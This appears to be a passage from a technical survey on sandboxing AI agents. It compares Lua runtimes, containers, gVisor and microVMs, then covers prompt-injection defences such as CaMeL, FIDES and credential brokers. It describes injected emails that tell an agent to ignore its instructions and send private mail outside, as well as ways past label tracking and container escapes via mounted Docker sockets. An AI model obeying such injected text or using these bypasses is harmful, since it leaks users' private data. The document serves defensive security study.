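Published start-up times differ widely, partly because people time different things. *Nanvix* (Segarra, Penna and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a small web server took to answer its first request, including setting up its network devices. Sandlock's developers timed a command that prints one line. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed how long a gVisor sandbox takes to resume from a snapshot (a saved copy of its memory).

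| Sandbox | Typical time | Hardware | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain process, no sandbox | 3.3 ms | 20-core Intel Xeon server | Segarra and colleagues |
| Sandlock | 6 ms | AMD Ryzen 5 5500U workstation | *Sandlock* |
| Docker container | about 260 ms | AMD Ryzen 5 5500U workstation | *Sandlock* |
| gVisor, new | 161 ms | 20-core Intel Xeon server | Segarra and colleagues |
| gVisor, from a snapshot | 320 ms, plus 3.1 ms per MB | two 48-core AMD EPYC 7552 processors | Sivaraman and colleagues |
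| Firecracker, booting Linux | 1,055 ms | 20-core Intel Xeon server | Segarra and colleagues |
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | 69 ms | 20-core Intel Xeon server | Segarra and colleagues |

The Docker row's figure and the gVisor figure come from different machines and different tests, so comparing them doesn't establish that containers start more slowly than gVisor. Typical times also don't reflect slow starts; the slowest 1% of gVisor starts took at least 1,185 ms, about seven times the median.

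Anthropic states that Firecracker can boot in under 125 ms, but that covers only the virtual machine, while the 1,055 ms also includes the network devices and the web server. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper about the Edera virtual-machine product, gives older, slower measurements: Docker took 0.57 seconds to start, gVisor 0.68, Kata Containers (which run each container in a small virtual machine) 1.9 and Firecracker 2.4.

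To start an embedded Lua runtime, the host only creates a new Lua state in its own memory, without starting a process. This should take less than the 3.3 ms that a new process needed to start and answer a request.

#### Memory

A new Lua state typically uses tens of kilobytes of memory. Firecracker adds less than 5 MiB per microVM, according to Anthropic, but the guest kernel and the program need additional memory.

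Segarra and colleagues filled 1 GiB of memory with copies of their web server. Giving each copy a minimal virtual machine without an operating system reduced the number that fitted by a factor of about 3.5. Adding a very small operating system reduced it by a similar factor again, and a microVM with ordinary Linux used roughly ten times as much memory as that. Multiplied together, these ratios suggest a Linux microVM needs on the order of 100 times the memory of a plain process. The ratio is this large because the server is tiny, and it would be far smaller for a program that loads gigabytes of data.

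Nanvix is a small operating system designed to narrow this gap. Each program gets a virtual machine with a minimal kernel, and a second virtual machine handles files and networking for all of one customer's programs. A new program starts in about 7 ms if the second machine is already running, or 28 ms if it isn't. Nanvix is an early prototype, and compiled programs have to be rebuilt for it.

#### Loading Python packages

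For Python agents, packages often take longer to load than the sandbox takes to start. Sivaraman and colleagues timed a container that needed pandas, PyTorch and NLTK on a machine with no copy of the image. The sandbox was ready after 17.4 seconds, and downloading and unpacking the image layer that held the packages took 15.0 of those seconds. Even with the packages already on disk, importing just one of them took between 1.0 and 7.3 seconds.

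Their system, Readie, keeps a few dozen snapshots of sandboxes that have already imported popular packages. When a program arrives, Readie chooses the snapshot with the lowest expected cost:

```text
start-up time = 0.32 s
              + 0.0031 s × megabytes of packages in the snapshot
              + time to import any packages that the snapshot lacks
```

With Readie, programs in the main test were ready after 0.77 seconds on average, compared with about 4.9 seconds when one large image was used for all programs. Programs written without knowledge of Readie's training data took longer, at 1.86 seconds.

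A platform can also start sandboxes before anyone needs them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) reports that the Kubernetes project Agent Sandbox keeps pools of them ready. The paper also warns against giving a used sandbox to another user. Files or running programs left by the first user could affect the second.

#### The cost of each tool call

Once a sandbox is running, it would slow the refund script only slightly. In tests by Segarra and colleagues, a request to a running server and its reply took 121 microseconds with a plain process, 240 with Firecracker and 387 with gVisor. If each of the script's 202 tool calls had the same extra delay, Firecracker would add about 24 ms and gVisor about 54 ms to a run that already takes a second.

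Opening a network connection adds more delay. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 ms each time. A script that opened a new connection for each of 200 calls would lose 0.4 to 1.0 seconds, which it could reduce by reusing connections. The slowdown is greatest for programs that open and close many files, which Anthropic says can run up to 200 times slower. This could matter for an agent that compiles software in gVisor.

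### Tool calls on one side, arbitrary programs on the other

A language sandbox gives the host a precise view of what a script is doing. When the refund script sends its report, the host function receives a group name and a text. If the same program ran in a container and contacted the mail server itself, the kernel would see something like this:

```text
host function:       send_report("support-leads", "4071: Dana Reyes\n...")

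container's kernel:  connect to 10.0.0.12, port 587
                     write 1,318 bytes (encrypted)
```

The host function can reject an unknown group or a text that is too long. The kernel can allow or block the connection, but the encrypted bytes would look much the same whether the report went to the intended group or to an outsider.

Sandlock offers finer control than most process sandboxes because an operator can permit web requests by method, host and path. For encrypted connections, this works only if the program accepts a certificate that lets Sandlock read the traffic. Sandlock can also show the host a command's arguments before the command runs. Its developers use this to monitor a program, not to contain it, because hostile code can rename a forbidden tool or include its own version.

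An operator can get typed control over a container too. The container has no network access and can affect the outside world only through a broker that accepts `search_tickets`, `get_account` and `send_report`. The broker checks each request as a host function would. The program can still act freely inside the container, such as by writing files or starting other programs, and these actions don't appear to the host as tool calls. A script in a restricted Lua runtime can do these things only if the host provides a function for them.

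A Lua runtime cannot use existing software. If an agent needs pandas to clean a spreadsheet, the host's developers must provide a function for the job or let the agent run Python somewhere else. The developers often can't predict what an agent will need. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, the agent imported new packages after its first step. Being able to add software as needed probably helps explain why a plain shell scored higher than a fixed set of tools on Mak and colleagues' office tasks.

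Virtual machines also have gaps. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five sandboxes for coding agents on macOS, using 23 tests of what an agent could do in them. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19, and the other three each passed 12.

A host can also combine the two approaches. An agent's Lua script calls ordinary tools through host functions, and one of those functions, perhaps `run_python`, sends code to a new microVM and returns the output as text. The host keeps precise control over the refund and the report, and only the data analysis needs the microVM.

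| | Embedded Lua | Container | gVisor | Firecracker microVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | the interpreter, inside the host process | the host's kernel | gVisor's kernel, then the host's | the hypervisor and the processor |
| Code that must be correct | interpreter, bridge and host functions: tens of thousands of lines, plus the host's own | container runtime and the host's kernel: millions of lines | gVisor, plus the part of the host's kernel it uses | Firecracker, KVM and the parts of the host's kernel they use |
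| Start-up | under 3.3 ms | about 260 ms | 161 ms | 1,055 ms, or 69 ms from a snapshot |
| Memory per instance | tens of kilobytes, plus the script's data | the program's own, plus a little in the kernel | the program's own, plus gVisor | under 5 MiB, plus the guest kernel and the program |
| Programs supported | Lua scripts | nearly all Linux programs | most Linux programs | nearly all Linux programs |
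| What the host can control | each tool call and its arguments | files, network, system calls, resources | files, network, resources | virtual disks, network, communication channels, resources |
| Consequence of one flaw | a memory error exposes the whole host process | a kernel flaw exposes the machine and every container on it | a flaw in gVisor leaves the attacker facing the host's kernel | a guest-kernel flaw stays in the microVM, while a hypervisor flaw exposes the machine |

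The start-up times in the table come from the measurements above and are approximate, so they don't give an exact ranking. The last row depends on where the host application runs. For example, CVE-2025-49844 exposed the whole Redis server process, but if Redis ran in its own container with no other secrets in it, an exploit would have compromised the database but not the host machine.

### Secrets that leak through timing

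Code can sometimes work out a secret by timing an operation, without reading the secret directly. This kind of leak is called a side channel.

The best-known example is Spectre, a group of processor flaws that researchers disclosed in 2018. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it accessed remains in the cache, a small, fast memory. A program can then time its own memory accesses and use the fast ones to infer what the discarded instructions read. A check in the interpreter may not prevent this, because the processor can run the instructions that follow the check before the check finishes.

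An embedded Lua script runs in the same process that holds the host's passwords, so an attack of this kind could in principle reveal them even if the interpreter had no bugs. The attack would be difficult from standard Lua, which runs many machine instructions for each step of the script and so gives an attacker little control over the processor. LuaJIT gives more control because it compiles the script to machine code. The attacker also needs a precise clock, and Luau, LuaSandbox and Lua.ex all leave `os.clock` available. A host can remove it or round its results, but a script may still repeat its measurements or find another way to measure time. Moving the interpreter to a process that contains no secrets is a better defence. Chrome's developers did something similar when they gave each website its own process.

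Separate virtual machines don't remove the problem if they share hardware. Segarra and colleagues list two things that a cloud provider cannot safely do with different customers' programs:

- It cannot run them at the same time on sibling cores, which share parts of the processor.
- It cannot store identical blocks of their memory only once. Writing to a shared block takes longer, because the kernel has to copy it first, so one customer could detect what another has in memory.

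A virtual machine snapshot shared by several customers must not contain anything that any one customer's code has influenced. After each restore, the guest must reseed its random number generator, since otherwise every copy could produce the same secret keys.

Containers can also affect each other through the kernel. In *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025), one program worked with memory for 80 minutes while up to seven others started alongside it. The program slowed down in an ordinary container and in gVisor because the programs competed for locks in the host's kernel. It didn't slow down in Firecracker, because the guest had already obtained its memory from the host. The experiment measured interference and did not test whether data could be stolen, but a program that can measure its own slowdown can tell when another program is busy.

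A tool may leak information through its response time no matter where the script runs. Suppose `search_tickets` keeps recent results in a cache shared by all customers. A script could search for a company's name and learn from a fast response that another customer had recently searched for it. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this, but running the script in a microVM does not, because the cache belongs to the host.

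### A hypothetical calculation for two layers

People often justify a second layer by saying that an attacker must break both. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose a Lua interpreter runs in a container, the interpreter has an exploitable flaw 5% of the time, and the container has one 2% of the time. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both are present is the product:

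```text
interpreter flaw:      5%                (about 18 days a year)
container flaw:        2%                (about 7 days a year)
both, if independent:  5% × 2% = 0.1%    (about 9 hours a year)
```

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that both kinds of flaw occur only while the operator is behind on updates, which is 10% of the time. During those periods the interpreter is vulnerable half the time and the container a fifth of the time. Each layer's own figure is the same as before, but the two now coincide ten times as often:

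```text
interpreter flaw:      10% × 50%        = 5%
container flaw:        10% × 20%        = 2%
both:                  10% × 50% × 20%  = 1%
```

Layers can also share a component. If an operator puts a process sandbox such as Sandlock inside a container, both depend on the same kernel, so one kernel flaw may defeat both. A language sandbox and a microVM share much less code.

Three common mistakes let an attacker skip the container altogether, so that the 5% for the interpreter is the only figure that counts.

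The first is a shared credential. If the container also holds the database password, as in the example near the start, the customer records are exposed 5% of the time instead of 0.1%.

A writable mount, a host directory that code in the container can change, has a similar effect if the host later runs something from it. Tactus mounts the user's project directory by default and relies on Git to make changes reviewable and reversible. This helps only if somebody reviews the changes before running the project's code. For example, an attacker could alter a build script that the developer later runs outside the container. An operator can mount the directory read-only, or have the workflow write to a separate directory from which the host never runs anything.

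An exposed control socket is the worst of the three. Docker accepts commands through a socket, a file-like connection point, which operators sometimes mount in a container so that a program there can start other containers. Docker normally runs with full privileges and will give a new container any access to the host that the request specifies. Code that reaches the socket therefore controls the machine without exploiting any flaw in Docker or the kernel. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't help, because code can still send commands through it. Anthropic's example of a hardened container also mounts a socket, but it connects to a proxy that can restrict requests to approved destinations.

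## Harm through permitted tools, and where credentials are kept

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent email about Project X and send the summary to her manager. The host provides three functions: `read_inbox`, `send_mail`, and `ask_model`, which has a language model answer a question about some text. The agent might write this:

```lua
local messages = read_inbox("Project X", 20)
local summary = ask_model("Summarise the progress.", messages)
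send_mail("manager@example.com", summary)
```

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same task, with a hostile email that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the agent reads the emails before it writes its script, it may obey and send private text out through `send_mail`.

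This is misuse, because the script only calls functions that the host gave it. The Lua runtime has worked correctly, and so has any container around it, since the operator allowed the connection to the mail server. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) likewise notes that even inside gVisor or a microVM, an injected prompt can make an agent send sensitive data in a plausible email if the sandbox permits outgoing mail.

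The script above is safer because the agent writes it before reading any email. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* recommends this order because a hostile message cannot add a step to a plan that is already fixed. But the message can still change the data that passes between the steps. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a case where a model with access to private notes drafts a reply to an email. An injected instruction makes the model quote the notes in its draft, and the agent sends the draft as planned.

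### Fewer tools and narrower arguments

A host can restrict a function to the stages of a task that need it. In an example from *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, an agent calculates a total and then emails it. During the calculation it has a calculator but no email function, so an instruction injected at that stage cannot make it send anything. Tactus' *Threat Modeling and Guardrails* splits a similar job into drafting, review and sending, and makes the sending tool available only after approval. It also advises never giving the model that tool, so that the model only produces a draft and ordinary code decides whether to send it.

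In Tactus, that ordinary code is the Lua workflow, which the same chapter classes as untrusted. Stages written in Lua protect a well-meant workflow from a misled model, but the author of a hostile workflow can leave them out. A platform that runs strangers' workflows has to enforce the stages in the host, for instance by refusing `send_mail` until the host itself has recorded an approval.

Limiting the arguments a tool accepts works no matter who wrote the script. The host could replace `send_mail(to, text)` with `send_to_manager(text)` and look up the address itself, so text in a hostile email can no longer change who receives the message. For jobs that need more flexibility, Tactus suggests a list of permitted addresses or domains, a maximum message size and rules for attachments. The host can also make `read_inbox` return only the project's folder, so the script has less data to leak.

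These limits don't restrict the content of the text. An attacker who controls a web page could put a phishing message into a report that the agent then emails, as planned, to a chief executive.

### Approval by a person

Tactus workflows can call `Human.approve`, which pauses the run until somebody answers or a timeout passes. As with stages, a hostile workflow can omit the call. It can also mislead the approver, because the script supplies the wording of the question. It might display "Send the weekly summary?" and then send something else.

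The approval is more reliable inside `send_mail`, where the host shows the real recipient and text, waits for an answer, and sends exactly what the person saw. *Tactus* partly supports this by letting a request carry an expiry date and fingerprints of the records it concerns, but the host application has to check that nothing has changed since the request was made.

The channel also affects how much the approver sees. Tactus lets a platform present the same request as a web dialog, a Slack message or an SMS. Its SMS example, "Deploy v2.1.0 to prod? Reply YES or NO", gives the approver very little information. Somebody approving an email needs to see the address and the full text.

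### No network in the container, and a broker outside it

By default, Tactus runs its container without network access, so neither code that escapes the Lua runtime nor a faulty tool in the container can contact an attacker's server. But an agent has to reach its model provider, and it usually also needs a password or key for other services. Tactus handles this with its broker, which runs on the host and holds the credentials.

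Tactus' *Secretless Execution* describes how a model call works:

1. The Lua workflow starts an agent turn, which needs a reply from a language model. The runtime in the container has no API key and no connection to the provider.
2. The runtime passes the request to the broker through the container's standard input and output, the text streams that every program has.
3. The broker calls the provider with its own key.
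4. As the reply arrives, the broker streams it back through the same channel.
5. The runtime records the reply and shows it to the user, and the workflow continues.

A script can also request a host tool by name, as in `Host.call("host.ping", {value = 1})`. So far the broker handles only model calls and the tools on a very short allow-list, and it rejects any other tool. Tactus' developers intend to put email behind the broker too, and they present this as a design for production use.

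The pattern also applies to software other than agents. Help Net Security's *Secretless Broker* describes an open-source program that fetches passwords from a vault and uses them to connect applications to databases and other servers, without ever giving the applications the passwords.

A broker greatly reduces what an attacker can take away. A stolen mail password works from anywhere until somebody changes it, and it bypasses every limit on recipients and message size. With a broker, the attacker can act only during the run and through requests that the broker checks. But the broker is still a confused deputy, like any other host function, and will send private text to the wrong person if the request passes those checks, as `send_mail` would.

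If the broker runs on another machine, the container needs a network connection to reach it, so the operator has to add network rules that permit only the broker's address.

#### Four kinds of tool, two trust zones

Tactus' developers distinguish four types of tool by where each one runs. The last column shows what this means for credentials.

| Type of tool | Where it runs | Where a credential for it would be |
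|---|---|---|
| Lua tools | in the Lua runtime | within reach of the script |
| MCP tool servers | in processes that the runtime starts | in the container |
| Python plugins | loaded into the runtime | in the process that runs Lua |
| Brokered host tools | outside the sandbox | on the host |

According to Tactus, tool servers and plugins share the runtime's trust zone unless the operator isolates a tool server. So by default there are only two trust zones, and only brokered tools are outside the container.

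This matters for ordinary tools that need a key. In an example on the package page, Tactus starts a tool server and gives it `PLEXUS_API_KEY` as an environment variable. If that server runs in the container, the key is there too, and code that escapes the Lua runtime may be able to read it. Tactus refuses to pass common API-key variables into the container, but a key for a less common service could still get in. The developers plan to run each such tool in its own container with only the secrets it needs, but have not built this yet.

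#### The directory that Tactus shares by default

The package page promises "No filesystem access by default". Yet Tactus mounts the user's current directory in the container as `/workspace`, with permission to write, and gives workflows built-in functions for using it:

```lua
local content = File.read("/workspace/data.txt")
File.write("/workspace/output.json", result_json)
```

The promise is true of the language model, which gets file tools only if a workflow lists them. But the developers apply it to code in the restricted Lua runtime and use it to argue that platforms can safely run strangers' workflows. The promise is false for those workflows under the default settings, because their authors can read and change the project's files without any tool from the operator. The developers could accurately promise that the code has no access outside the working directory.

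The mount can also expose API keys despite the broker if the project directory contains the configuration file mentioned earlier, where Tactus' own example stores them. Git can reverse unwanted changes but not a disclosure, and `git diff` does not show that a file was read.

An operator who runs untrusted workflows can turn the mount off by setting `mount_current_dir: false` in a YAML file next to the workflow. The same file can mount any directory on the host, so a platform that accepts workflow files from strangers should not accept YAML files from them.

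### CaMeL and the origin of each value

None of these defences checks whether a recipient is entitled to read the text that an email contains. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds that check. It uses a restricted form of Python, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no tool results, and writes a program for the task.
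2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program has to interpret untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into a variable that the privileged model never reads.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function inspects the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

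Labels have to survive when a program combines values. Costa and colleagues, whose own system FIDES also tracks labels, give the usual rules for a result made from *a* and *b*. Its writers are all the people who could have influenced it:

```text
writers(result) = writers(a) ∪ writers(b)
readers(result) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)
```

Suppose the user, her manager and a client may all read the Project X emails, but only the user and her manager may read the internal notes. If the agent summarises both, the permitted readers are those on both lists:

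```text
{user, manager, client} ∩ {user, manager} = {user, manager}
```

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states the matching policy that data may leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The interpreter therefore allows the summary to go to the manager but blocks it from going to the client or an attacker, regardless of what the hostile email contained or how the model reworded the notes.

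Another policy can require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. The manager's address passes because the user supplied it, but an address that the quarantined model extracted from an email does not. This stops an attacker from supplying the recipient's address, but also blocks a reasonable request such as "reply to the address Bob gives in his message".

#### Results on AgentDojo

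AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do simulated tasks, such as banking, while their tools return text with injected instructions. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, with and without CaMeL's policy checks. They ran each task three times without attacks and paired it with nine attacks. Some of the attacked runs did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

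| Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Even with the checks off, CaMeL defeats most attacks here because it still fixes the program before reading untrusted data. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the program never contains the call the attacker needs. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The exact size of that reduction is uncertain because there were only 16 tasks.

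*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extended AgentDojo to multi-agent systems. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time against undefended systems and 0.2% of the time when each agent used CaMeL with no policies set. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack once it had suitable policies. With the same policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. Without policy checks, every design they tested, including FIDES, let practical attacks through.

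Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%, but the reference they give for it is to an unrelated paper.

A low attack rate can also hide how little an agent accomplishes. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and found that CaMeL's programs usually retrieved the data but stopped before finishing the user's task.

CaMeL also uses more tokens, though how many depends on the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version, which sends the whole history back to the planner at every step.

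#### Leaks and successors

Garby and colleagues found ways for private information to get past CaMeL's labels. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program assigns to it. If a secret determines whether an assignment happens, a skipped assignment leaves the variable labelled public even though its value reveals the secret. CaMeL also reruns failed programs from an ordinary Python loop outside the tracked interpreter. Each refusal can reveal one bit about a secret, and the loop lets an attacker collect many bits.

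With the checks off, two attacks succeeded because of one unusual task, which told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could determine which tools ran. Fixing a program in advance gives little protection if the program will carry out whatever instructions it reads.

LLMbda labels every value by rules that its designers proved sound with a proof checker. The agent practises in an artificial environment until its program works and only then runs it on real data, so the system has no untracked retry loop. A program may also explicitly accept a particular untrusted value, which allows some tasks that strict rules would forbid. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with enforcement on, twice as many as CaMeL. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked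 runs.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different gap when one CaMeL agent calls another. They asked a main agent to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The main agent passed the summary to a notification agent as part of an instruction. The notification agent treated the instruction as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the attacker's text and added an email to an outside address, even though each agent had followed its own rules. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, and no attack succeeded against it in their tests. It completes fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

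CaMeL also checks its policies one call at a time, only when the program reaches that call. CaMeLoT, a tool by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it makes any call. It converts the program into a finite set of states and tests every path against rules, for example that a ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns that path to the model, which can then repair its program. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe program.

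Cautious tracking can restrict too much, because a model's answer normally inherits the labels of everything the model read. *Sightline* (2026) calls the unnecessary labels "label creep". Its method estimates which inputs influenced an answer and keeps only their labels. In an AgentDojo test, this removed more label creep than any of seven other methods, and none of the 34 attack calls got through. But the estimate can be wrong, so the method gives a weaker guarantee than keeping every label.

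### Why a container cannot apply the same rule

A container's kernel handles the inbox script as a process that receives bytes from a mail server and later sends bytes to one. The script and the model mix several texts in memory, and no system call records which sentence came from which message. The kernel could safely protect the notes only by blocking all outgoing data once the process has read anything private, which would also block the summary for the manager. CaMeL can distinguish leaking the notes from sending the summary because its interpreter executes every operation on the values and can inspect each tool call's arguments.

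A restricted Lua runtime sees the same operations but doesn't label anything. If `read_inbox` returns an ordinary Lua string, nothing distinguishes it from a string that the script's author typed. A host could add labels without changing the interpreter by returning opaque handles instead of text:

1. `read_inbox` returns a handle, while the host keeps the messages and a list of their permitted readers.
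2. `ask_model` accepts the handle, stores the summary on the host with the combined label, and returns a new handle.
3. `send_mail` looks up the summary's label and refuses any recipient who is not a permitted reader.

FIDES does something similar by storing untrusted tool results in variables and showing the planner only their names. If a broker holds the texts and labels, this protection would survive a memory error in Lua, because the interpreter never has the private text. But the script can then no longer search or sort the messages itself, so the host has to provide functions for that.

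### What value tracking misses

A policy can be too broad. If the notes' label lists all employees as readers, a hostile email can cause the notes to be sent to any employee, including one whose account the attacker controls. CaMeL needs a policy function for each tool, and Tallam and Miller warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. FIDES can let a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text influence an important action because the answer carries only one bit, but that is enough to get a payment approved if the question was whether an invoice is genuine.

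Labels also don't indicate whether a text is true. A permitted sender may send the manager, who is a permitted reader, a summary that contains the attacker's false figures. Both attacks that succeeded against LLMbda were of this kind. The user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tallam and Miller add that a summary may repeat a hidden instruction, such as a request to forward a file, and the person who reads it may comply.

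Some information leaks without passing through a labelled value. If a program makes one web request for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can count the requests learns the number. Costa and colleagues accept leaks through the choice and order of tool calls, because preventing all of them would also block too many useful tasks.

When a policy refuses a legitimate call, the system can ask the user to approve it, but this works only if the user reads the question. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, and Tallam and Miller warn that people approve warnings by reflex, though neither group measured how often this happens with agents. Tallam and Miller would let an agent read public data without asking, but would require a quick confirmation for changes to the user's own files when untrusted data is involved, and multi-factor approval for sending email and making payments. In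 the inbox example, the user would then be asked only about the message to her manager, not about every email the agent reads.
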